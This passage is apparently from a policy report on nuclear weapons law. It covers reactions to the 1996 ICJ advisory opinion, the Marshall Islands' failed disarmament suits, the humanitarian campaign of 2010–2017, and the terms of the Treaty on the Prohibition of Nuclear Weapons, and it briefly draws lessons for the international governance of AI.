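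They also inferred from the Court's treatment of customary law that "State practice, not rhetoric" is decisive in showing what states believe the law to be. This inference goes further than the judges did, and the International Law Commission's method requires separate evidence of practice and belief. If practice were enough to prove both, the nuclear-armed states could preserve the legality of their weapons by continuing to possess them.

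The other nuclear powers responded to the opinion on 14 November 1996 in the UN committee that deals with disarmament, as recorded verbatim in the United Nations' *First Committee 22nd Meeting* (1996). France's delegate said the opinion showed that nuclear weapons could be lawful in exceptional cases of self-defence, although the Court had said only that it could not decide whether they would be. He also called the opinion fully compatible with France's policy of deterring any attack on its "vital interests", a broader category than the survival clause covers.

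Russia's delegate complained that a draft resolution on the opinion left out the important fact that the Court had found no international law prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons in any way. The delegate was right that the Court found no comprehensive ban, but ignored its finding that most uses would break humanitarian law. Britain's ambassador noted that the Court had been unable to definitively answer the question before it.

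China responded differently from the other four recognised nuclear powers. Its delegate, Sha Zukang, said the opinion was not in itself a solution and called for treaties banning the first use of nuclear weapons and, eventually, their possession. China had little to lose by taking this position, because when it acquired nuclear weapons it had promised never to use them first.

Opponents of nuclear weapons claimed just as confidently that the opinion supported them. Alyn Ware, a disarmament campaigner who had helped bring the question to the Court, described a "flurry of claims and counter-claims". His *The World Court and Nuclear Weapons* recounts that the nuclear powers argued they would use the weapons only in extreme circumstances, which the Court had left open. Their critics pointed to the judges' unanimous finding that any use should comply with humanitarian law, however extreme the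 circumstances. The critics had the better textual argument, because the unanimous finding contains no exception for states in extreme circumstances. But the survival clause is in the same list of conclusions, so a government that wanted an exception could quote it.

### The vote on starting negotiations

The draft resolution that Russia disliked came from Malaysia. Paragraph 3 repeated the Court's unanimous conclusion that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Paragraph 4 called on all states to start those negotiations in 1997, with the aim of an early treaty banning the weapons. The General Assembly voted on each paragraph separately before adopting the whole text on 10 December 1996. The country lists that the United Nations (1996) published give this breakdown, in the order for, against and abstaining:

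| Group | Paragraph 3: the duty exists | Paragraph 4: start talks in 1997 | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's nine nuclear-armed states | 4–3–2 | 4–3–2 | 4–4–1 |
| Other NATO members at the time | 8–1–3 | 0–12–0 | 0–9–3 |
| Australia, Japan and South Korea | 2–0–1 | 0–0–3 | 0–0–3 |
| All other states | 125–3–14 | 106–12–24 | 111–9–25 |
| Total | 139–7–20 | 110–27–29 | 115–22–32 |

Eight of America's non-nuclear NATO allies accepted that there was a legal duty to negotiate, but none voted to start negotiations. Germany's delegate said his government fully shared the Court's conclusion on disarmament, but voted against the resolution as a whole because of the way it used the opinion. Belgium, speaking also for the Netherlands and Luxembourg, called the opinion "indivisible" and objected to singling out one paragraph. Japan's delegate said that using nuclear weapons was clearly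 contrary to the spirit of humanity behind international law, but Japan abstained, preferring to begin with a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

The United States voted against both paragraphs. Its delegate argued that the Court's words about bringing negotiations to a conclusion did not seem to change the duty, because anyone who negotiates in good faith is already seeking a successful conclusion. On that reading, states would not have to actually achieve disarmament, which was the most demanding part of the Court's finding. She also objected that the resolution quoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty selectively. She said it left out the treaty's reference to "general and complete disarmament", which covers conventional forces too, and so seemed to excuse countries without nuclear weapons from any responsibility.

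Her practical argument was stronger. The United States planned to discuss further reductions with Russia as soon as Russia ratified START II, their 1993 arms treaty. She doubted that a large conference could handle the trade-offs and tailored inspections such agreements need. Still, preferring a different forum does not explain voting against a paragraph that only stated the duty.

Four of today's nuclear-armed states (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) voted for everything. Their votes are weak evidence of commitment, because universal negotiations would require nothing of them until the other nuclear powers agreed to take part, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

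No such talks opened in 1997, and the Assembly has kept repeating its call. The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2000) passed by 119 votes to 28, with 22 abstentions. Its resolution of the same title (2024) passed by 135 to 35, with 15 abstentions. Compared with 1996, twenty more states voted in favour and thirteen more voted against, while abstentions fell by more than half. NATO's growth from 16 members to 32 probably explains part of the increase in opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution again on 1 December 2025, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) then wrote to every government asking what it had done to implement the resolution.

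The majority supporting the resolutions has grown, but so has the opposition, which still includes states whose practice matters most. The larger majority is therefore weaker evidence of an emerging customary rule than it would normally be. After almost three decades, the resolutions show that most governments want negotiations, which was already clear in 1996.

### Whether any policy changed

No nuclear-armed state is known to have changed its doctrine because of the opinion. A few years later, Ware found that four of the five recognised nuclear powers still had policies allowing them to use nuclear weapons first, and that work on new weapons continued. American and Russian arsenals did shrink, but largely through bilateral arms control that began before the Court was involved. The two countries signed START I in 1991 and further treaties in 2002 and 2010.

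American guidance from 2013 is the best candidate for a change in targeting rules prompted by the opinion. The Pentagon reported to Congress that year that nuclear war plans must distinguish civilians from military targets, keep civilian harm proportionate and never deliberately target civilians. The Court had applied these principles to nuclear weapons in 1996. But American lawyers had already accepted in their pleadings that humanitarian law governed the weapons, so the opinion may have contributed nothing to the guidance.

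The opinion briefly influenced a court in Scotland. In 1999 a sheriff (a local judge) directed a jury to acquit three women who had damaged a research barge connected with Britain's Trident nuclear submarines. Their defence relied partly on the opinion. Scotland's High Court rejected the sheriff's reasoning in 2001. It found nothing illegal in Britain's deployment of Trident that could excuse the damage.

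### Nine applications and three cases

An advisory opinion has no defendant, and the nuclear powers had shown that they could easily tolerate one. The Marshall Islands tried to obtain a judgment that would bind them to the duty to negotiate disarmament.

The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, had an unusual claim to be heard because the United States, which administered the islands under a UN mandate after the Second World War, repeatedly tested nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014 it filed separate applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that each had failed to negotiate nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) describes the case against Britain. The Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had not negotiated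 in good faith, was improving its arsenal and planning to keep it indefinitely, and had obstructed other states' efforts to begin talks. It asked the Court to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself.

Only three of the nine applications became cases, those against India, Pakistan and Britain, which had made standing declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states to consent to jurisdiction in its case, but none did, so the Court never entered those applications on its list. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, did not have to file a defence.

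India and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its disarmament clause could not bind them. According to *Separate opinion of Judge Tomka*, the Marshall Islands instead asked for a declaration that India had violated customary law. The case against India could have settled whether the duty to negotiate binds every state, which the judges had left unclear in 1996.

Britain raised five preliminary objections. It argued that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, and that exclusions in the two countries' declarations barred the case. It also said that the Court could not proceed without the other nuclear powers, whose interests were at stake, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The judges ruled only on whether a dispute had existed.

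### What counts as a dispute

The International Court of Justice can hear a lawsuit only if the two states have a legal dispute. Its predecessor defined a dispute in 1924 as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact". One side must positively oppose the other's claim. In the British case, the Court said that whether a dispute exists is a question of substance, not form. A state relying on standing declarations need not negotiate first, protest formally or warn the other side that it intends to sue (paragraph 38).

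In paragraph 41, the judges made the test harder to meet. They wrote that a dispute exists when the evidence shows that the defendant "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the other state positively opposed its views. In principle, the defendant must have this awareness on the day the case begins. It cannot come from the lawsuit itself, because the defendant would then have had no chance to respond to the complaint before the proceedings started (paragraph 43).

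The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, but the Court thought this was an exhortation that accused nobody of breaking the law. The Marshall Islands was much more direct at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, where it said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. The judges still found this insufficient because Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the speech did not specify what Britain in particular was doing wrong (paragraphs 49 and 50).

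The Marshall Islands replied that the speech was public and easy to find online. It also pointed to the two countries' votes at the UN, such as those in December 2013, when it supported a General Assembly resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations and Britain voted against. The Court answered in paragraph 56 that such resolutions contain many propositions, so a vote on the whole text does not show a state's position on each of them. Britain's decision to modernise its arsenal could not establish a dispute either, because the Marshall Islands had not complained specifically about it beforehand.

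In fairness, a government should know what another state accuses it of before it has to defend itself in The Hague, but Britain can hardly have doubted that the disagreement existed. For years it had opposed resolutions demanding the negotiations that the Marshall Islands said it owed, and the Marshall Islands cited statements in Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that defended the renewal of British nuclear weapons as consistent with the treaty. The judgment also leaves future applicants in an odd position, because the law does not require them to give notice, but without it they may struggle to prove that the defendant knew of their complaint.

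### A tied court

The judges split eight to eight on whether a dispute with Britain existed, and President Ronny Abraham of France used his casting vote to decide that none did. They then held by nine votes to seven that the case could not proceed to the merits. The extra vote came from Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia, who believed that a dispute existed but that the Court could not judge Britain's conduct without also judging nuclear powers that were absent from the case.

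In the cases against India and Pakistan, the objection succeeded by nine votes to seven. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* notes that Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia was the only judge to distinguish the British case from the other two. He saw no dispute with India or Pakistan because both had consistently supported disarmament. Their UN votes for negotiations, which had required no concessions from them, may therefore have helped them in court.

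The dissenters mainly objected that the majority had invented the awareness requirement. Judge James Crawford of Australia observed that the International Court of Justice had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed at the time of filing. Judge Julia Sebutinde of Uganda called the requirement "formalistic and alien" to the Court's case law, and Yusuf thought it an undesirable departure from the Court's consistent decisions. The dissenters included Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president in 1996, whom the Marshall Islands had appointed as its judge for the case.

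Crawford also invoked an older principle that the Court should not dismiss a case over a defect that the applicant could easily cure by filing again. In theory, the Marshall Islands could have sent Britain a detailed letter of complaint and then refiled. But the most tangible legal change to come out of the lawsuit was that Britain became harder to sue. In February 2017, it amended its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had also consented and joined the proceedings. It also began to require six months' written notice of any claim.

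Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, wrote that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The votes give this charge some support, since all six judges from nuclear-armed countries sided with Britain. But nationality is weak evidence of motive, and judges from such countries had disagreed with one another in 1996. It is safer to criticize the majority for choosing a new and demanding test when the old one would probably have let the Marshall Islands continue.

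The Court never decided whether the three governments had broken their obligations. A parallel suit in the United States also left the question unanswered, because a federal appeals court held in 2017 that American judges could not enforce the treaty's disarmament clause.

### The opinion at thirty

Lawyers and campaigners met in The Hague on 8 and 9 July 2026 to mark the opinion's thirtieth anniversary. *Remarks of John Burroughs* (Burroughs, 2026) gave the most ambitious reading of the duty to disarm, arguing that the Court's reasoning "virtually compels" the conclusion that the duty binds all states. Burroughs, an analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy who had represented the Marshall Islands, relied on unanimous General Assembly resolutions as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also suggested that the judges had in effect applied a broad duty to prevent catastrophic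 harm.

That interpretation is plausible, but the judges did not say so explicitly in 1996, and the case against India ended before they could confirm it. Burroughs also insisted that nuclear disarmament need not wait until countries give up their other weapons. Russia came close to saying the opposite at the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it wanted nuclear disarmament "seamlessly integrated" into general and complete disarmament. The United States had made a related argument in 1996. On this reasoning, countries can put off nuclear disarmament for as long as the world has armies.

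Charles Moxley, who teaches nuclear weapons law at Fordham University, praised the Court for applying humanitarian law to the weapons and for holding that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. But in *Comments of Charles J. Moxley, Jr* (2026), he counted the judges' refusal to analyse risk among the opinion's most fundamental failures. A government must decide whether a strike would be lawful before launching it, when it can know only probabilities. The law therefore needs a threshold for how likely an unlawful result must be before the strike itself becomes illegal, and the Court never set one. He also objected that the judges gave no authority for their apparent assumption that one conceivable lawful use is enough to defeat a complete ban.

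Burroughs and Moxley want nuclear weapons abolished. McNeill and Neubauer, defending the American position, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They thought an adviser may properly tell a client that the law is unclear, and that most states could accept the result. Policy has not changed in thirty years, which suggests they were right about the states that mattered most to them.

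Jana Baldus reached a less partisan conclusion in the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026). She credited the opinion with supporting the humanitarian arguments that later led to the prohibition treaty. She also thought it left little legal room for the nuclear threats that Russian and American leaders had recently made. But reliance on deterrence had become more entrenched even as the legal case against it grew stronger, and Baldus doubted that legal arguments alone would end that reliance.

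An advisory opinion on catastrophic AI would probably meet the same resistance if the governments of the leading developers disagreed with it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* reports that in May 2026, 141 countries voted for a resolution backing the Court's opinion on climate change and eight, including the United States, voted against it. An opinion on AI could give legislators, campaigners and treaty negotiators an authoritative argument, but it could not compel the United States or China to restrain their companies. A country that wanted to sue would need the defendant's consent, and after the Marshall Islands' defeat it would be wise to first send that government a specific written complaint.

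## The humanitarian campaign that produced a ban treaty, 2010–2017

By 2010 opponents of nuclear weapons had a legal opinion acceptable to the nuclear powers and a yearly UN resolution calling for talks that never began. Over the next seven years a group of governments and campaigners shifted their argument from whether deterrence was legal to what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and then wrote a treaty without the states that owned the weapons.

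### From doctrine to casualties

The campaign took its main argument from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which aids victims of war and promotes humanitarian law. On 20 April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told ambassadors in Geneva that the nuclear debate could not rest only on "military doctrines and power politics". Kellenberger (2010), in *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, recalled that a Red Cross delegate had been the first foreign doctor to assess the effects of the bomb in Hiroshima. The organisation had also just studied whether it or any other agency could help the victims of a nuclear attack, and had found little international capacity and no realistic plan. A nuclear bomb destroys hospitals, and its radiation goes on killing for years. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki the death toll grew two- to threefold over the five years after the bombings.

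Kellenberger said he found it difficult to envisage any use of nuclear weapons that would comply with humanitarian law, which is slightly weaker than saying that none exists. He avoided the question that had split the Court in 1996 by asking governments never to use the weapons again "regardless of their views on the legality of such use". He also called for a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons.

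The next month, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their five-yearly review in New York. These reviews work by consensus, so the five recognised nuclear powers had to accept the result. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2015) reprints the key sentence, in which the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The sentence imposed no obligations. It was useful mainly because the nuclear powers, having agreed to it, could not easily claim afterwards that the subject was out of place.

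Campaigners had a practical reason to discuss casualties instead of security. Governments with nuclear arsenals can claim to know best about military strategy, and much of what they know is secret, but a country without nuclear weapons has as much at stake as any other when the subject is fallout, famine and burns. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a critical study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, accepted that the focus on casualties had put the burden on defenders of the weapons to show how a nuclear strike would stay limited, and thought they had hardly tried. Heads of government ignored the humanitarian debate and left it to foreign ministry officials, who were often poorly prepared to argue about military scenarios.

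### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear explosions do to people. The James Martin Center's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) contains the three chairs' summaries.

In March 2013, delegates from 127 states met in Oslo to hear experts on emergency response, health, development and the environment. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, drew three conclusions. The first was that no state or international body was likely to be able to help the victims of a nuclear explosion adequately, and that it might be impossible to build that capacity. The second was that the effects of past use and testing had been devastating, both immediately and in the long term. The third was that the effects of an explosion would cross borders, whatever its cause. The five recognised nuclear powers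 stayed away without giving reasons, according to Global Issues' *'Humanitarian Diplomacy' Fights Nukes* (2013).

Little of this was new. In a joint statement the following month, eighty governments acknowledged that people had known about these consequences since the weapons were invented, but that disarmament talks had consistently ignored them. The Court had described the same dangers in 1996. The conferences added detail, especially about the failure of relief efforts, and brought the evidence to diplomats who did not usually work on nuclear policy.

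The next conference, in Nayarit, Mexico, drew 146 states in February 2014. The Marshall Islands made the speech there that it later relied on in its lawsuit against Britain. Experts estimated that rebuilding schools, health services and trade after a nuclear explosion would take several decades, and that the poor would suffer most. They also spent more time on how an explosion might happen by accident, through human error or a cyberattack on command networks. The Mexican chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, then went well beyond the evidence by announcing that the time had come for a diplomatic process, with a timetable, leading to a legally binding instrument. He called Nayarit "a point of no return". This was his own view, and no delegation voted on it.

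The third conference, at Vienna in December 2014, drew 158 states, including the United States for the first time. The Austrian chair concluded that even a low probability of a nuclear explosion was an unacceptable risk because the consequences would be catastrophic. The Court had refused to make this sort of judgment in 1996, when it declined to quantify the risk of escalation.

The chair did not quantify the risk either, and the argument included the danger of keeping nuclear weapons but left out the danger of a large conventional war that they might have prevented, which is what supporters of deterrence worry about. Campaigners had a stronger case on the size of the possible harm. Perkovich mentions studies suggesting that a war with a hundred relatively simple nuclear bombs could disrupt the climate enough to cause a famine affecting more than a billion people. If that is even roughly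 right, countries far from any nuclear dispute have good reason to want a say in nuclear weapons policy.

The American delegate at Vienna acknowledged that radioactive particles from her country's tests had ended up in American children. She said that understanding the consequences of nuclear war drove American disarmament efforts. The United States had cut its stockpile by 85 percent since 1967, but it would not support a ban or a fixed timetable for elimination.

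### The Humanitarian Pledge

After the chair's summary, Austria read out a separate pledge "solely in her national capacity". The summary had to reflect the views of all participants, including the Americans, while a pledge only had to suit the countries that chose to join it. Austria promised to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and called on parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to "fill the legal gap" concerning them. Other governments adopted the text as the Humanitarian Pledge. More than 120 had done so by August 2016, according to *UN talks conclude*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36.

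Supporters used "legal gap" to mean that treaties expressly prohibited biological and chemical weapons but no equivalent treaty covered nuclear weapons. The Vienna chair had said that no comprehensive rule banned their possession, transfer, production and use. Supporters of the pledge therefore accepted one of the Court's least welcome findings and proposed to close the gap. Some umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for protection, denied that any gap existed because they believed the Non-Proliferation Treaty already provided the framework for disarmament.

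Two joint statements at that treaty's 2015 review show where governments agreed and where they did not. Austria, speaking for 159 states, declared that humanity's survival required that nuclear weapons never be used again "under any circumstances". Two days later Australia spoke for 26 states, mostly NATO members. They welcomed the Austrian statement and agreed that nuclear war must never occur, but insisted that disarmament needed the nuclear-armed states' cooperation and that there were "no short cuts". Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both statements. The two are compatible, because a government can accept everything the conferences established about burns, fallout and famine and still think a ban without the nuclear powers is a poor way to prevent them.

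### Stigma first, possessors later

Campaigners planned to stigmatize nuclear weapons, get willing states to ban them, and leave elimination until the nuclear-armed states were ready to take part. This sequence rested on a historical premise that Gómez Robledo stated at Nayarit: "in the past, weapons have been eliminated after they have been outlawed".

The closest models were the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area). When consensus talks on landmines produced only weak restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban, and they signed it in Ottawa the next year. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases campaigners documented injuries to civilians, medium-sized countries did the diplomacy, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.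 The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007 as a coalition of campaign groups, applied the same method to nuclear weapons.

A treaty can put pressure on states outside it by changing what its members are willing to do for them. In its report, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (UN General Assembly, 2016), a UN working group on disarmament discussed possible bans on hosting another country's nuclear weapons, letting nuclear-armed ships into port, helping to plan nuclear strikes, and financing the weapons. A nuclear power relies on other countries for some of this help, and their governments could withdraw it without the nuclear power's consent. Supporters also hoped that a ban would change public attitudes, so that having nuclear weapons brought a country embarrassment instead of prestige.

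ICAN and Austria did not expect the nuclear powers to sign up quickly. Perkovich quotes supporters who conceded that a ban would not "magically" make anyone give up the bomb, but thought it would make the weapons less attractive to keep or acquire. Austria's main argument was against the alternative, which was to go step by step. *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes Austria as suggesting that advocates of this approach essentially wanted to avoid any step that might weaken deterrence. If so, waiting for their agreement would have delayed a ban indefinitely.

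The strategy also explains why large cuts in arsenals did not satisfy the campaign, which objected to nuclear weapons themselves and not just to their number. Perkovich compares a nuclear power boasting of its reductions to a slaveholder who used to own a hundred slaves and now owns thirty-two.

The historical precedents are weaker than Gómez Robledo's remark suggests. Armies could replace landmines with other weapons fairly easily, whereas several governments regard nuclear weapons as the basis of their security. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty against them. Perkovich argues that nuclear powers accepted that treaty partly because they would still have nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. States sometimes outlawed a weapon before eliminating it, but that doesn't show that a ban will persuade the main owners to give up their weapons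 when they reject the ban itself.

Public pressure also works unevenly, because campaigners can lobby politicians in London or Tokyo much more easily than in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Perkovich feared that a ban might therefore divide democratic allies and embolden their adversaries, though he admitted that this was hard to assess.

### A forum without a veto

By 2016 the established disarmament bodies had been stuck for years. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's main negotiating forum, had not negotiated under an agreed programme of work for two decades. The UN Disarmament Commission, a separate discussion body, had produced nothing of substance since 1999, and the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. These bodies work by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can stop them from starting talks on a ban.

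The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority vote, or by two-thirds on important questions. In December 2015 it set up a working group, open to every UN member, to discuss what legal measures a world without nuclear weapons would need. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. UNIDIR reports that the five recognised nuclear powers had opposed the group from the outset because they thought only a consensus-based process could include everyone. That argument is reasonable for a treaty to dismantle warheads, which needs the participation of the states that have them, but a consensus rule would also have let those states block any treaty.

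The working group considered several kinds of agreement. Many governments wanted a comprehensive convention with inspections and deadlines for destroying arsenals, but acknowledged that it would work only if the nuclear powers took part. Others suggested a framework agreement, with more detailed protocols to follow. The advantage of a simple ban was that states could negotiate it and bring it into force without universal support. The forum therefore helped determine the treaty's content, since a majority without nuclear weapons could write a prohibition but could not settle how the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads.

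About two dozen states, most of them American allies, preferred what they called the "progressive approach". They wanted to bring the nuclear test-ban treaty into force, stop the production of bomb material and reduce arsenals to very low numbers before negotiating a final legal framework. UNIDIR points out that everyone agreed a prohibition would eventually be necessary. They disagreed about whether it should come before, during or after elimination.

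On the last day, 19 August, most delegations expected to adopt a compromise report by consensus. It recorded "widespread support" for negotiations in 2017 and noted that 24 states disagreed. Australia, acting for fourteen states that objected to this wording, unexpectedly demanded a vote, although these states had earlier insisted on consensus. Guatemala responded by proposing stronger wording that recommended the negotiations outright, and won the vote.

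Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee approved it despite what Arms Control Today's *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* calls aggressive lobbying by the United States, Russia, Britain and France. In December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 71/258, deciding to hold a conference in New York to negotiate a binding treaty that would ban nuclear weapons, as a step towards eliminating them. Under paragraph 10, the conference would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure unless the participants agreed otherwise, so no single participant could block the result.

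| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2015 | General Assembly creates the working group | 138–12–34 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group accepts Guatemala's amendment | 62–27–8 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group adopts its report | 68–22–13 |
| 27 October 2016 | Assembly committee approves negotiations | 123–38–16 |
| 23 December 2016 | Full Assembly adopts resolution 71/258 | 113–35–13 |
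| 7 July 2017 | Negotiating conference adopts the treaty | 122–1–1 |

The UN General Assembly's country-by-country record for 23 December shows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voting against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea, which had supported the proposal in committee, did not vote. Nine of the 159 states behind Austria's 2015 statement also voted no, including Japan, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, whose government had changed since it hosted the first humanitarian conference. All four had publicly agreed that nuclear weapons must never be used again under any circumstances, but they relied on American protection and opposed a treaty that would have complicated their alliances.

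Perkovich calculated that more than 60 percent of the world's states supported the talks, but more than 60 percent of the world's population lived in states that did not. He thought the campaign's moral claim was stronger than its democratic one, since a nuclear war could kill people in countries that had no part in it.

### Three objections and the replies

On the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that it would not lead to "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon", because it did not address the security concerns that they said made deterrence necessary. Supporters argued in the working group that collective security should come before national interest, and that nuclear weapons make the population of the country that has them less safe. They did not claim that a ban would by itself eliminate any weapons.

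This reply answers the charge that the treaty was naive, but it does not explain how a weaker country could survive an invasion by a much stronger one. Perkovich pressed that problem, which the Court had left open in its survival clause. He noted that the Security Council might authorise other states to help the victim, but most states capable of such an invasion can veto this. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons never showed that using them in such a crisis would leave their own people better off, and neither side could measure the dangers it was comparing.

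Critics also argued that nobody could verify a ban this simple. Inspectors would have to account for bomb material whose quantities are uncertain even in official records, and Perkovich notes that outsiders had never verified the dismantling of warheads except in South Africa. The UN resolution itself acknowledged that verifiable destruction would require further measures. Supporters described the ban as a partial step and left those details to later talks with the nuclear powers. This was sensible, since Costa Rica and Ireland could hardly design inspections of American warheads without American help, but it meant that a nuclear power considering membership could not know what inspections it or its rivals would face.

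The third objection was that a new treaty would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan warned that negotiating without the nuclear powers would deepen divisions, including among countries without nuclear weapons. Supporters answered that Article VI already obliged the older treaty's parties to pursue effective disarmament measures, and that a ban was one of them. UNIDIR thought the complaint about division confused cause and effect, because the nuclear powers' failure to keep earlier promises was a fundamental cause of the split. The evidence favours UNIDIR's view. The parties had agreed on 22 disarmament actions in 2010, and Perkovich cites a campaign group's assessment that only five had seen clear progress by 2015. The test-ban treaty, which was supposed to be the first of the careful steps towards disarmament, was also not in force.

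### The negotiations and the Dutch vote

The conference met for a week in March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July, under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. No nuclear-armed state attended. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, according to *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017).

With the main opponents absent, delegates argued about how strict the ban should be. Cuba and Iran wanted to prohibit financing nuclear weapons and moving them through a member's territory, but Brazil and Mexico objected. Sweden and Switzerland wanted tougher inspections of civilian nuclear programmes, but Brazil opposed making a voluntary standard compulsory. Two days before the negotiations ended, delegates also argued about whether to let members withdraw. Whyte Gómez left out the contested additions and kept the withdrawal clause so that as many states as possible would support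 the text.

The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to host another state's, or to help anyone do these things. The nuclear-armed states were absent from the negotiations, but they can still join. Such a state may destroy its arsenal and then join, or it may join first, take its weapons out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan with deadlines for destroying them. An international authority would check the destruction, but the conference left members to choose that authority later.

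Whyte Gómez was ready to adopt the treaty by consensus. PassBlue's *At the UN, a New Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Is Adopted* (2017) reports that officials had already announced this when the Netherlands asked for a formal vote so that it could vote no. Its delegates said the treaty conflicted with Dutch obligations to NATO, contained provisions that nobody could verify, and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Singapore abstained because the conference had not adopted provisions it wanted. The other 122 states voted in favour.

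Governments that fear catastrophic AI could take the same route. A majority in the General Assembly could call a conference on superintelligence, which could adopt a ban even if the United States and China stayed away. Evidence of possible harm would probably persuade many countries that do not build advanced AI to join, because they would share the danger and have little to give up. The nuclear campaign gives less reason to expect such evidence to persuade the states that do build it, or their close allies. Japan and Norway agreed with the campaign about what nuclear weapons do to people, but still voted against negotiating a ban.

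## Who joined the ban treaty, who refused, and what it changed

The prohibition treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2017 and took effect on 22 January 2021, ninety days after Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify it. Its supporters hoped that a ban would make nuclear weapons harder to defend, finance and share, even if the nuclear powers stayed out. By the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to judge whether most of those hopes had been met.

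### What members promise

Article 1, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), prohibits every stage of nuclear weapons activity, from development and testing to possession, stationing and use. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do any of these things, threaten to use the weapons, transfer or receive them, or give or accept help with a forbidden activity.

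For members, the words "under any circumstances" settle the question the Court left open in 1996. A member facing conquest may not use nuclear weapons to save itself, or encourage an ally to use them on its behalf. Article 16 bars reservations, so a nuclear power could not join with a self-defence exception like the one France attached to its promise to Latin America.

The clause on assistance causes umbrella states the most difficulty. The treaty doesn't define assistance, but Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly audit by an aid organisation that supports the treaty, reads the clause broadly, to include endorsing a nuclear doctrine, helping to plan nuclear strikes, joining exercises that rehearse them, and making key components. On that reading, 38 states, including all 33 umbrella states, did something in 2025 that the clause forbids members to do.

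A state can ally with a nuclear power without breaching the prohibition treaty. The Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies of the United States and full members of the prohibition treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid does not class either as an umbrella state. A NATO government could in principle join too, but it would have to stop endorsing the alliance's nuclear policy.

The treaty's ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons is narrower than it looks. Norwegian People's Aid, which monitors compliance, found that no state made a prohibited threat in 2025, despite aggressive talk in some nuclear-armed countries. So even a monitor sympathetic to the treaty doesn't count everyday deterrence as a threat. This makes little practical difference to members, because the treaty already forbids them to possess nuclear weapons.

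### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state disarm before joining, or join first and destroy its weapons under an agreed plan. A state that joins first has to negotiate the plan with an international authority, which submits it to the members for approval. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the members gave these states up to ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension. They gave countries that host another state's weapons ninety days to remove them. Norwegian People's Aid lists seven host countries in 2025: Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

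A state that disarms before joining the treaty must still accept inspection if it had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty. It must let the authority verify that its programme is gone for good. The rule does not cover South Africa, a member that dismantled its small arsenal decades earlier.

Article 4 does not make one country's disarmament depend on another's, so if India joined, it would have to destroy its arsenal on schedule whatever Pakistan and China did. Few governments that see nuclear weapons as protection against a particular rival would accept that. Article 8 allows members to agree additional protocols on elimination, so rivals could negotiate a joint timetable first and then join together, but they would have negotiated most of their disarmament outside the treaty.

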